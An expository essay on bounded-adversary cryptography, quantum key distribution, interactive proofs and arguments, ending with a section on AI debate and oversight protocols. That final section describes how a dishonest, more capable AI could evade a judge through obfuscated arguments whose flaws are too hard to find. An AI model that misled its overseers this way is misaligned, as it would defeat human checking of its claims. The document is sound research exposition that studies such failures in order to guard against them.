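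In practice, the main obstacle is not the quadratic gap but the need for Alice and Bob to transmit more than Eve can store. If they have a terabyte each, its square is about 6 × 10^25 bits, or eight trillion terabytes, and transmission would become a problem much earlier. Sending one exabyte (a million terabytes) at a terabit per second takes about three months, and large data centres already hold more than an exabyte. The half petabyte that Cachin and Maurer allowed Eve in 1997 now fits on a few dozen hard drives. They acknowledged the underlying weakness, which is that doubling the storage an attack needs only doubles the attacker's cost, whereas a single extra key bit doubles the work of a brute-force search on an ordinary cipher.

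### Why traffic stored today matters

A storage limit has a major advantage over a limit on computing because it has to hold only during the broadcast. Even if Eve later has far more memory and knows which positions Alice and Bob used, she can't recover the bits she didn't save. Cryptographers call this everlasting security, where the adversary is bounded while the protocol runs and unbounded afterwards.

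Ordinary public-key encryption gives no such protection. Suppose Alice sends a medical archive in 2026 that must stay secret until 2056. Eve records the ciphertext and the key exchange, which takes almost no effort, and waits for an algorithm or computer that can break the encryption. If one appears in the next thirty years, she can read the archive. If Alice changes to a stronger scheme in 2030, it protects only what she sends from then on, because Eve still has the earlier recording.

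Authentication is different. Bob checks Alice's signature when the message arrives, and someone who learns to forge it in 2040 cannot go back and interfere with a conversation that ended in 2026. So a hardness assumption that holds for an afternoon can be enough to authenticate a key exchange, while one that protects secrecy must hold for as long as the secret matters. (Signed contracts are an exception, because people may check them decades later.)

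This makes it useful to combine assumptions. *On Bounded Storage Key Agreement and One-Way Functions* (2024) gives a key agreement protocol that assumes both one-way functions and a storage limit. It needs a single long transmission, only slightly longer than Eve's memory, even if the gap between her memory and the honest parties' is far more than quadratic. With a second long transmission, the key stays secret even if someone breaks the one-way function afterwards.

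### Sealed hardware

Alice could put s0 and s1 on a chip and hand it to Bob. The chip outputs whichever string he asks for and destroys the other. If the chip works as intended, this is an oblivious transfer without a dealer or a noisy line.

Alice has to trust that Bob cannot open the chip and read both strings. She must also be sure that he can't reset it, for instance by cutting the power at the right moment, since that would let him query it again. Bob has to trust that the chip doesn't send his choice to Alice by radio or store it for her to read later. He can lower that risk by keeping the chip in a shielded box and never giving it back.

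The guarantee for Alice is everlasting only if the chip erases the unused string. If the chip still stores the string but doesn't output it, Bob can keep the chip until microscopes are good enough to read the string.

### Quantum key distribution

In 1984, Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed a way to agree on a key that relies on quantum physics instead of a limit on Eve's equipment. Alice sends single photons, each carrying one random bit in its polarisation. For each photon, she chooses at random between an upright code (vertical for 0, horizontal for 1) and a diagonal one. Bob measures each photon in one of the two codes, also chosen at random. If he chose Alice's code, he gets her bit; otherwise, his result is random. They then announce their codes but not their bits, and keep the bits for which their codes match, about half of the total.

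Eve cannot copy a photon, and she doesn't know Alice's code while the photon is in flight. If she measures every photon and sends Bob a replacement, she picks the wrong code half the time, and half of those replacements give Bob the wrong bit. A quarter of the kept bits are then wrong. If Alice and Bob compare 100 of them in public, the probability that they find no error is 0.75^100, or about 3 × 10^−13. Eve can cause fewer errors by measuring fewer photons, but Alice and Bob can use the error rate to estimate how much she may know and remove it by privacy amplification.

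The security is everlasting because Eve has to interfere while the photons are travelling. But Alice and Bob need an authenticated channel for the public comparison. Otherwise Eve can sit between them and run the protocol with each of them while posing as the other. She then shares one key with Alice and another with Bob, and neither of them notices an error. A short shared key and one-time tags are enough for authentication, and Alice and Bob can set aside part of each new key to authenticate the next run. Quantum key distribution can therefore turn a short shared key into an endless supply of key, but it does not help parties who have no way to authenticate each other.

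Key agreement from noise has the same gap. In 1997, Maurer observed in *Information-Theoretically Secure Secret-Key Agreement by NOT Authenticated Public Discussion* that every such protocol in the literature, quantum or not, assumed an authenticated channel. He found that Alice and Bob can sometimes do without one, but not if Eve can turn her data into a convincing imitation of theirs. In the satellite example, she can do this by flipping one in eight of her bits at random, which raises her error rate from 10% to 20%, so that Alice can no longer tell her from Bob.

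The proof also assumes that the lasers and detectors behave as the theory describes, and real devices sometimes don't.

### Why quantum physics does not give commitments

Quantum key distribution protects two people who trust each other from an outsider. In the 1990s researchers hoped that quantum methods would also protect two people who distrust each other, starting with commitments. In 1997 Dominic Mayers, and independently Hoi-Kwong Lo and H. F. Chau, proved that no quantum commitment can be secure against both sides if both have unlimited computing power.

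A simple scheme shows what goes wrong. To commit to 0, Alice sends Bob a photon that carries a random bit in the upright code. To commit to 1, she uses the diagonal code. She opens the commitment by naming the code and the bit, which Bob checks by measuring the photon. Until then, he can learn nothing about her choice, because a photon carrying a random bit looks the same in either code. Using 100 photons seems to bind Alice, since a sender who followed the scheme and then changed her mind would have to guess Bob's 100 measurement results.

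But Alice can prepare pairs of entangled photons, send Bob one photon from each pair and keep the other. She then measures her photons in the upright code to open a 0, or in the diagonal code to open a 1. Either way, she learns exactly what Bob will find, so she can wait until she opens the commitment to choose the bit.

Mayers, Lo and Chau showed that an attack of this kind always exists. Alice replaces every coin toss in the protocol with a quantum superposition, which she keeps. If Bob's part looks the same for both bits, some operation on Alice's part alone turns a commitment to 0 into a commitment to 1. If Bob's part looks almost the same, the operation succeeds with probability close to 1. This is the quantum counterpart of the classical attack, in which an unbounded Alice searches for coin tosses that would have produced the same messages for the other bit. Oblivious transfer is impossible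 too, because Alice and Bob could use it to build commitments.

The attack requires Alice to store her photons undisturbed until she opens the commitment, which is very difficult. Damgård, Fehr and colleagues (2005), in *Cryptography In the Bounded Quantum-Storage Model*, based protocols for commitment and oblivious transfer on the assumption that a cheater can't store enough qubits (quantum bits). Honest users need no quantum memory at all, while a cheater has to store at least half as many qubits as the protocol transmits. As with ordinary storage, building a larger memory later doesn't help. Barhoush and Salvail, in *Powerful Primitives in the Bounded Quantum Storage Model* (2025), extended the approach to programs that the recipient can run only once.

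Each substitute moves the trust somewhere else:

| Substitute | Who or what supplies it | What it makes possible | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated randomness | A dealer, before the inputs exist | Any joint computation, but without fairness | A dealer who sides with one participant, keeps a copy or hands out false numbers |
| Oblivious transfer | A dealer, noise, hardware or a hardness assumption | The same | Failure of whatever supplies it |
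| Noisy channel | Nature, if the noise has a known minimum | Key agreement and oblivious transfer | A better receiver than the designer assumed |
| Limited storage | The cost of memory during the broadcast | Key agreement and oblivious transfer, both everlasting | An adversary who records enough of the broadcast |
| Sealed hardware | A participant or a manufacturer | Oblivious transfer | Opening or resetting the chip, or a hidden transmitter |
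| Quantum channel | Physics, plus an authenticated channel | Everlasting key agreement, but no commitments | An impostor, or devices that don't match the theory |
| Quantum channel with limited quantum storage | Physics and the difficulty of storing qubits | Commitments and oblivious transfer, both everlasting | A large quantum memory while the protocol runs |

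## Can a weak checker verify the claims of a much stronger prover?

The unbounded party, so far treated as a threat to secrets, could also supply answers that nobody else can compute. Whoever asks for an answer then needs a way to check it without redoing the work. An ordinary computer that can make random choices can check a surprisingly wide range of mathematical claims made by an untrusted party with unlimited computing power.

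*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) sought to extend the class NP, which covers proofs that can be "written down in a book", to include proofs that can be "explained in class", where the listeners ask questions. In an interactive proof, a verifier who runs in polynomial time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. László Babai proposed a similar system in the same year, with King Arthur as the verifier and the wizard Merlin as the prover. In *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, he describes Merlin as "infinitely intelligent but never trusted".

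An interactive proof must be complete and sound. It is complete if Merlin can almost always convince Arthur of a true claim. It is sound if no prover, whatever its strategy or computing power, has more than a small probability of convincing him of a false one. Goldwasser and her co-authors point out that Arthur has to trust only his own coin tosses and doesn't even have to know the machine he is talking to.

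### Guessing a hidden coin toss

One of their examples concerns squares modulo a number. Among the eight numbers below 15 that share no factor with 15, only 1 and 4 are squares modulo 15. Suppose Merlin claims that 2 is not a square. Arthur secretly picks one of the eight numbers, z, and tosses a coin. He sends Merlin z² for heads or 2z² for tails, and Merlin has to say how the coin landed.

If the claim is true, Merlin can always tell how the coin landed, because heads gives 1 or 4 and tails gives 2 or 8. If he had falsely claimed that 4 is not a square, tails would give 4z², which is also 1 or 4 with equal probability. Arthur's message would then contain no information about the coin, so unlimited computing power wouldn't help Merlin, just as it doesn't help Eve against a one-time pad. He would be right half the time, and the probability of his guessing 20 tosses in a row would be about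 one in a million.

Arthur could not settle the question himself if the modulus were a product of two large secret primes, as in Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme.

The protocol works only if Arthur hides his coin tosses. In Babai's version, Merlin sees all of them, but Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that Arthur can verify exactly the same claims in both versions, as Babai and Moran (1988) report.

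### The sum-check protocol

Merlin can prove that a 3-SAT problem has a solution by naming one. Proving that none of the 2^300 settings of 300 switches satisfies every rule is harder. A new algebraic technique showed that interaction helps with such claims, though theorists had generally believed it would not. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced the technique to verify the permanent of a matrix, and other researchers soon adapted it to counting solutions.

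The first step is to turn each rule into a polynomial. A rule that fails only if switch 1 is off, switch 2 is on and switch 3 is off becomes 1 − (1 − x1)·x2·(1 − x3), which is 0 for that combination and 1 for all others. The product of these polynomials is 1 for a setting that satisfies every rule and 0 otherwise. Its sum over all settings is the number of solutions, and Merlin has to prove that this sum is 0.

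A polynomial in two variables is enough to show how he does this. Let

g(x1, x2) = x1·x2 + x1

Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the true sum is 3. Merlin claims it is 4. They calculate modulo p = 101.

1. Arthur asks for the sum over x2 alone, with x1 left as a variable X. The true answer is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 3X. Merlin can't send that, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3 and Arthur would notice. He needs a different line whose values add up to 4, such as 2X + 1.
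2. Arthur picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 40, and puts it in place of X. Merlin's line gives 81, while the true line gives 120, which is 19 modulo 101. Merlin now has to defend the claim that g(40, 0) + g(40, 1) = 81.
3. Arthur asks for g(40, X). The true answer is 40X + 40, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 19. Merlin sends 41X + 20, whose values add up to 81.
4. Arthur picks another random number, say 7. Merlin's line gives 4. Arthur computes g(40, 7) himself, gets 17 and rejects the claim.

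| | Truth | Merlin's version |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 4 |
| First line | 3X | 2X + 1 |
| Its value at 40 | 19 | 81 |
| Second line | 40X + 40 | 41X + 20 |
| Its value at 7 | 17 | 4 |

Two different lines meet in at most one point. The first two meet at X = 1, so if Arthur had picked 1 instead of 40, Merlin's claim would have become true and Merlin could have answered honestly from then on. The second pair meets at X = 20, which gives Merlin a second chance to escape detection. Whichever lines he chooses, he escapes with probability at most 1/p per round, or 2/p in total. That is just under 2% for p = 101 and about 10^−38 for p = 2^127 − 1.

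Arthur must not reveal his random numbers too early. If Merlin knew in advance that the first one would be 40, he could send 26X + 90. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 modulo 101, and at 40 it has the same value as the true polynomial.

Arthur also has to check that Merlin's polynomial is a line. Otherwise Merlin could send a polynomial of degree 100 that is correct at every point except 0, where it is 1 instead of 0. Its values at 0 and 1 would add up to 4, and checking it at a random point would almost never expose the error. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof that the protocol is sound and notes that the argument depends on checking the degree.

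Babai, Fortnow and Lund's *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* shows that a lying Merlin escapes detection with probability at most dm/p when the polynomial has m variables and degree at most d in each. Otherwise, each lie forces him to lie again about a polynomial with one fewer variable, until Arthur can check the last claim by substituting numbers.

Suppose the 300 switches have 1,000 rules. They need a prime p above 2^300, because the number of solutions could be a nonzero multiple of a smaller prime and would then look like 0. The degrees of all the polynomials Merlin sends add up to at most 3,000, so if he lies, he escapes detection with probability at most 3,000/2^300, or about 10^−87. To prove his claim about all 2^300 settings, he sends at most 3,300 coefficients of 301 bits each, which is about a million bits, the length of Alice's novella.

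### IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that the two classes are the same.

PSPACE includes many questions about games, such as which player can force a win on a large board when the game must end after a limited number of moves. If Arthur plays Merlin and loses, he learns only that Merlin is the better player. With an interactive proof, Merlin can show him that he could force a win from the starting position whatever Arthur did.

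I have a winning strategy if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on until I win. In the polynomial, "there is a move" becomes a sum and "for every reply" becomes a product. Each product can double the degree, so after 300 replies Merlin's messages would be far too long for Arthur to read. Shamir added dummy variables to keep the degree low.

Merlin could also prove that a conjecture has no formal proof shorter than a million symbols. A computer could check every text under that length, one at a time, using little more memory than it needs to check one, but this would take far longer than the age of the universe.

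A single prover, however powerful, can't prove claims outside PSPACE to Arthur. Goldreich and Håstad (1997), in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication*, describe the tree of all possible conversations between Arthur and a prover. Averaging over Arthur's coin tosses at his turns and taking the best reply at the prover's turns gives the best prover's chance of success at the root. A computer can calculate this value with polynomial memory, so Arthur's own computer could have worked out anything that Merlin can prove to him, if he had waited long enough. Merlin saves Arthur an enormous amount of time, but he can't convince Arthur that an arbitrary program will eventually halt, because no computer can decide that question in general.

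Arthur also can't use the conversation to convince others. Anyone can write down a sum-check conversation that "proves" the sum is 4 by choosing 1 as the first random number. Babai and Moran suggest that people could agree on a public random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, and record Merlin's reply. But this works only if Arthur speaks once, at the start. In the sum-check protocol, each random number must come after Merlin's latest message, so later readers would have to trust whoever drew the numbers.

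### When the honest prover has an ordinary computer

No real machine could do Merlin's work, because for the 300 switches an honest prover would have to add up about 2^300 values. In *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a 2008 paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) asked what a verifier can check if the honest prover is limited to polynomial time. Dishonest provers may still have unlimited computing power. Researchers now call such proofs doubly efficient, because both honest parties can run them.

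Arthur could solve these problems himself in polynomial time, so the proof is useful only if checking it takes much less work than solving them. Suppose he has a million records and wants to know how many pairs match, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. A server does the work and sends him the number. To check it, Arthur and the server treat the computation as a circuit arranged in layers. Arthur starts with the claimed output and uses the sum-check protocol to reduce a claim about each layer to a claim about the layer before it. The last reduction leaves a claim about the records, which he checks himself.

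Arthur's work is proportional to the length of the input, multiplied by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of layers and the logarithm of the circuit's size. The comparisons can all run in parallel, and adding up their results in pairs takes 39 layers. His work is therefore about a million steps times a polynomial in numbers of a few dozen. The server's work is polynomial in the size of the circuit, whereas the honest prover in the earlier protocols needed more than polynomial work even after they were scaled down.

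The saving disappears if the computation is a long chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. Applying a hash function a trillion times in a row takes a circuit with at least a trillion layers, so checking the proof would be no less work for Arthur than doing the computation himself. The circuit must also follow a regular pattern that he can describe without reading all of it. If it is irregular, he has to process the whole circuit in advance, and he can use the result for only one proof.

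### Arguments

Sum-check gives Arthur a proof about as long as a novella for the 300 switches. That is too long for many purposes, and he can use much shorter proofs if he assumes that the prover is computationally bounded. A proof system that relies on this assumption is called an argument. False claims may have "proofs" that Arthur would accept, but finding one would take more computation than the prover has.

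The idea comes from *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, 1988), where the aim was to let a prover convince a verifier without revealing a secret, rather than to shorten proofs. No commitment scheme protects both sides unconditionally, so keeping the secret safe from an unbounded verifier requires assuming that the prover is bounded.

Joe Kilian showed in 1992 how short arguments can be:

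1. Merlin writes out a long proof in a redundant format, in which a false claim causes errors in so many places that Arthur would find one by reading a few random entries. Such formats grew out of work like Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*.
2. He hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single 256-bit value is left. He sends Arthur this value.
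3. Arthur names the entries that he wants to see.
4. Merlin sends those entries, with the other hash values that Arthur needs to recompute the final one.

If the proof has a trillion entries, each entry that Merlin reveals comes with 40 hash values, or 1,280 bytes. Revealing a hundred entries takes about 128 kilobytes, whereas the full proof would fill a large hard drive.

The hash stops Merlin from inventing answers after he sees the questions. To change an entry, he would need two inputs with the same hash value. An unbounded Merlin can find such pairs by search and so "prove" anything.

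Silvio Micali then removed the need for a conversation. Merlin computes Arthur's questions himself by hashing his own messages, so he can write down the whole argument and send it to anyone.

The two-variable example shows how this makes cheating easier. Suppose the first random number is the hash of Merlin's first line. In a live conversation he gets one attempt, but here he can privately try all 101 lines whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, looking for one whose hash is the point where it meets the true line. If the hash values behave like random numbers, he finds one with probability about 63%. With a prime near 2^127, the same search takes about 2^127 attempts, which is infeasible for a bounded Merlin but not for an unbounded one. Removing the conversation therefore turns the sum-check protocol, which was sound against every prover, into an argument, which is sound only against bounded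 provers.

Micali's security proof also treats the hash function's outputs as truly random. In 2017 Goldwasser and colleagues thought it highly questionable whether any actual function could replace this idealized one in general.

The short proofs in wide use are arguments. The best known is the zk-SNARK ("zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge"), which cryptocurrencies use to check transactions without revealing them or repeating the computation. Some zk-SNARKs combine the sum-check protocol with cryptographic commitments, which make the proof both short and secret (ZKProof, 2020). STARKs, the hash-based alternative, are also arguments (the "AR" in the name).

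Many zk-SNARKs rely on the hardness of a problem on an elliptic curve. Anyone who could solve that problem could produce valid-looking proofs of false statements, such as ownership of coins that never existed. As with signatures, a later break does not affect a live argument that the checker has already verified, but anyone who first reads a written argument after the break needs other evidence that it is not a forgery.

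### Why nobody expects short proofs against unbounded provers

Goldreich and Håstad gave a strong reason to doubt that proofs as short as Kilian's can be sound against every prover. If Arthur and Merlin exchange only 40 bits in total, there are about a trillion possible conversations. A computer can go through all of them and work out how well the best prover would do, using a random sample of Arthur's possible coin tosses because there are too many to try. It can then determine whether the claim is true without Merlin.

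If a problem has interactive proofs with c bits of conversation, a randomised algorithm can solve it in 2^O(c) steps, up to a polynomial factor. In Kilian's arguments, c is a fixed power of log n. If interactive proofs for all of NP were that short, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which almost nobody believes. This reasoning does not apply to arguments because there the best prover can always cheat, so its chance of success does not indicate whether the claim is true.

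OpenAI's and Anthropic's refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis weaken this evidence slightly. If 3-SAT with n switches had interactive proofs in which c grew more slowly than n, it could be solved in 2^o(n) steps. Before October 2026, that was a good reason to think such proofs impossible. An algorithm that fast now exists, so this reasoning no longer rules out proofs a little shorter than the obvious one. Proofs as short as Kilian's would still require a far faster algorithm.

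The bound has to count Arthur's messages as well as Merlin's, because in the protocol for squares Merlin sends only one bit per round, although the problem seems to be hard. In *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002) looked at the prover's messages alone. They proved that if a prover needs only b bits to show that a problem has a solution, there is also an interactive proof, with a constant number of rounds, that a problem has no solution. Its running time grows exponentially only in b. For NP-complete problems and very small b, such a proof would contradict widely held beliefs about complexity, so Merlin probably can't send many fewer bits than it takes to write down the solution.

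### Two provers in separate rooms

In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson let Arthur, the verifier, question two provers separately, as detectives do with suspects, so that neither could adjust its answers to fit the other's. The provers have unlimited computing power and may agree on a strategy beforehand, but neither hears what Arthur asks the other.

Suppose a short program specifies which of 2^100 points are linked. The provers claim that every point can be coloured red, green or blue so that linked points always differ. No one could write the colouring down. Arthur could ask for the colours of two linked points, but if only one link is faulty, he would almost certainly miss it. The provers must therefore encode the colouring as a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so a single fault affects nearly every value.

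This works only if the answers are fixed in advance. A single Merlin could adapt each answer to the questions before it. With two provers, Arthur puts all his questions, say 100 of them, to the first, then picks one at random and puts it to the second. The second prover has heard only that question, so its answer cannot depend on the other 99. If the first prover has changed even one answer to suit the earlier questions, Arthur has at least a 1% chance of noticing. After 10,000 repetitions, the chance that the provers are never caught is at most about 10^−44.

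Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXP, meaning that two provers can convince Arthur of exactly the claims in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time. These include claims that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can settle. IP = PSPACE does not establish this for a single prover, because nobody has proved that PSPACE contains any problem too hard for polynomial time.

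The theorem needs no hardness assumption, but the provers must be kept apart. If the first can radio Arthur's questions to the second, they are in effect one prover. Babai and his co-authors note that even the timing of a message could carry information, which Arthur can prevent by fixing the schedule in advance. The provers may talk between repetitions, as long as they are separated while Arthur questions them in each round.

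Distance can enforce the separation. Light takes 10 milliseconds to travel between provers 3,000 kilometres apart. If Arthur has a trusted device next to each prover, and both devices ask their questions at the same moment and require an answer within 10 milliseconds, neither answer can depend on the other question.

### Entangled provers

Distance does not prevent the provers from sharing entangled particles. They can't use these to send messages, but they can coordinate their answers better than with any plan agreed in advance. In a standard example, Arthur sends each prover a random bit, and each returns a bit. They win if the XOR of their answers equals the AND of the bits Arthur sent. If both always answer 0, they win 75% of the time, and without entanglement they can't do better. With entangled photons they can win about 85% of the time. *The Connes Embedding Problem*, a guided tour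 from 2021, concludes that a protocol which is sound against ordinary provers may accept false claims from entangled ones.

Entanglement greatly extends what Arthur can verify, even though it strengthens the provers, because stronger provers can also pass harder tests. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) proved in *MIP\*=RE* that two entangled provers can convince Arthur that a given program will eventually halt, even if it runs for longer than any time he could calculate in advance. If the program halts, the provers can win Arthur's game with probability 1, or as close to it as they like. If it never halts, they win with probability at most 1/2.

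RE is the class of problems for which a computer can confirm every "yes" answer in finite time. The problem of whether a program runs forever is not in RE, but it is in coRE, the class for which a computer can confirm every "no" answer in finite time. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) shows that under a different mathematical model of entanglement, Arthur can verify "yes" answers for exactly the problems in coRE.

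Neither theorem gives a practical test for halting. The honest provers would need unlimited computing power, and no computable formula gives an upper limit on the entanglement they would need. If there were such a formula, a computer could calculate their best chance of winning and so decide whether any given program halts.

### Only precise claims can be proved

In all these systems, the prover claims that a string x belongs to a set L, and both sides know exactly what L is. Babai and Moran remark that any theorem can be stated this way. But for many questions that people want answered, somebody has to choose L first.

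Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum mention volunteers who use their home computers to search radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. A volunteer could prove that a specified program reports no signal when run on a specified recording. This would assure Arthur that the volunteer had not skipped the work or made up the result. He would not learn from the proof whether the recording was genuine or whether the program could recognise a signal.

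The claim that a new drug is safe does not correspond to any formal language L. Arthur could replace it with a statement about a model, for example that a given dose harms fewer than one in 10,000 simulated patients. Merlin can prove that statement with a negligible chance of error, but the drug may still be dangerous because the model leaves something out. If Arthur lets Merlin choose the model, Merlin can look for one in which the statement is true.

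## When an AI is the stronger party, whom does computational hardness protect?

Alice's cipher protects her because Eve has to solve a hard problem to read the message, while Alice, who has the key, does not. When people check the work of an AI system more capable than themselves, hardness can work against them. If the system produces a false argument, or a program with a hidden flaw, the people checking it may have to solve a hard problem to find the error, in which case hardness protects the error from detection.

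Interactive proofs are sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but the best-known ones need a question with an exact mathematical definition. Whether a long contract is fair depends on human judgements about its clauses. Theorists model these judgements as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The sum-check protocol fails with such an oracle because it ends with Arthur, the verifier, evaluating a polynomial at numbers like 40 and 7, although the original variables could only be 0 or 1. If a variable records whether a clause is in the contract, a lawyer can judge the clause when the value is 0 or 1, but a value of 40 doesn't describe any contract the lawyer could read.

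A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold for every oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi point out in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that IP = PSPACE does not relativize, and that this led researchers to add a second prover.

### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a human judge. In the simplest version, the first debater claims that a computation of a trillion steps ends in "yes" and states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. The opponent picks the half that it says contains an error, and they repeat the procedure on that half. After 40 rounds, a single step is left, which the judge checks.

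If "yes" is wrong, at least one half of the computation must contain an error, so an opponent who knows the true contents of the memory can trace the error to a single step. That last step can be a human judgement, so the method works with any oracle. With it, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. Questioning independent copies of the debaters extends this to NEXP, as with two provers who cannot communicate.

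Both results assume that the debaters play optimally. But computations in PSPACE can take exponentially many steps, and an opponent who can't work out the state halfway through doesn't know which half to challenge.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, many about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem and illustrated it with prime numbers.

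Suppose the debate is about whether 91 is prime. By Fermat's little theorem, if 91 were prime, 2^90 would leave remainder 1 when divided by 91. The remainder is 64, so the honest debater knows that 91 is not prime without having found a factor. The dishonest debater argues that 91 is prime because no number from 2 to 5 divides it and no number from 6 to 9 does either. One of these two claims must be false, and 91 is small enough that anyone can see it is the second, because 91 = 7·13.

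Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number published as a factoring challenge. A primality test takes a few thousand multiplications, so both debaters know that the number has factors. But the honest debater can't say which half of the range contains one without factoring the number, because someone who could always pick the correct half would find a factor after about 1,000 rounds. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the factors are either, but doesn't need to. An unbounded honest debater would win immediately, so the hardness of factoring, which protects Bob's private key in RSA, protects the dishonest debater here.

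This trick might not fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that primality testing is easy and factoring is hard. Barnes and Christiano found no similar way to expose the obfuscated arguments in physics. Almost every step of an obfuscated argument is correct, so a judge who checks only some steps may see no difference from a true one. If an argument has a million steps and one flaw, checking 1,000 steps at random finds the flaw with probability 0.1%. True arguments were also long and fragile. The partial argument trees that Barnes and Christiano show for the honest side already have about 30 claims, with less than half the tree written out.

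Researchers studying debate between AIs concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, a version of NP in which the checker may toss coins. The honest debater must therefore produce an argument short enough for the judge to check in full. This is a serious restriction because experts are often justifiably confident of things they could not prove step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time.

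### Making the debater write everything down

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept this restriction in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and get a strong guarantee in return. The first debater must write out the whole argument, step by step. The opponent reads it and names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs about T·log T steps of computation, whether it wrote the argument or is challenging it, while the dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

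Obfuscation no longer works, because the honest opponent can find any flaw by checking the steps in order. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime, the dishonest debater would have to write out up to 2^1024 trial divisions instead of making two sweeping statements.

People's judgements vary, so the researchers also give a protocol for uncertain answers. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first debater excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, raters look at that study, and the first debater wins if the fraction who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

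This version requires that small errors in the predictions don't add up to a large one. If every predicted probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most K·δ, for some constant K. The number of human judgements grows with K², and with the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 takes about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A longer argument doesn't increase this number.

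The main limitation is that people must be able to check the whole argument in principle. An AI system that answers quickly using concepts it learned from data may have no such argument to write down.

### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) avoids the full write-up by no longer asking the opponent to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim, and human judgement settles the final bet.

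Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime because none of ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator knows that one range contains the smaller factor, but not which one. If all ten are equally likely, it gives each "no factor here" claim a probability of 90%. A prover that bets 90% is too low gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the other, so it gains nothing on average. It could gain on average only if it knew something about where the factor is.

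The theorem has different limits on computing power for the two sides:

- **Soundness.** For every prover of a given strength, there is an estimator with somewhat more computing power that keeps the prover from profiting from false claims, on average over the questions. This holds even if the prover's argument is obfuscated.
- **Completeness.** An honest prover can earn a guaranteed reward against any estimator, even an unbounded one, if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable.

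Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if ten of the 40 are flawed. If those ten are chosen at random, each of the 40 is flawed with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all of its ten subclaims is more fragile. If one subclaim chosen at random is false, each is wrong with probability only 1/10 but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 10.

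The protocol therefore works better for evidence that accumulates than for chains of reasoning in which every step matters. It rejects unstable arguments even if they are true, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated false ones. The researchers suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and save this protocol for less exact ones. The definition of stability needed correction. The July 2026 version of the paper repairs an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

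The proven bound on the estimator's computation is high. If the debate has d levels, the honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), so the estimator's errors must be smaller than that. The bound grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, or roughly ρ^(2d). If each claim has q subclaims, the fully written argument has up to q^d steps, so the bound can guarantee less computation than the full argument only if ρ² is less than q. For ρ = 4, this requires at least 17 subclaims per claim, which makes another factor in the bound, 2^(3q), greater than 10^15. Real estimators may need much less computation, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

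It also doesn't show how to find the estimator. The proof constructs it by a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, and in general only exponential computation could supply them. The non-uniform attacker with built-in advice could also exist without any practical way to find it, but here the defender may have that problem.

### Checking a single AI system

Every form of debate needs an honest participant. Chen and colleagues object that it may be unrealistic to assume that one of the two systems is truthful, or that both are equally capable. They return to a single prover and instead require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

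Suppose a result depends on a million human judgements and is 1%-robust. To pass off a false result, a prover must then misstate more than 10,000 judgements. Someone who checks 500 judgements at random has a less than 0.7% chance of missing every misstatement. Without robustness, spot checks can fail completely, because one false answer might change the result. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no efficient method of this kind can work for every computation with an oracle.

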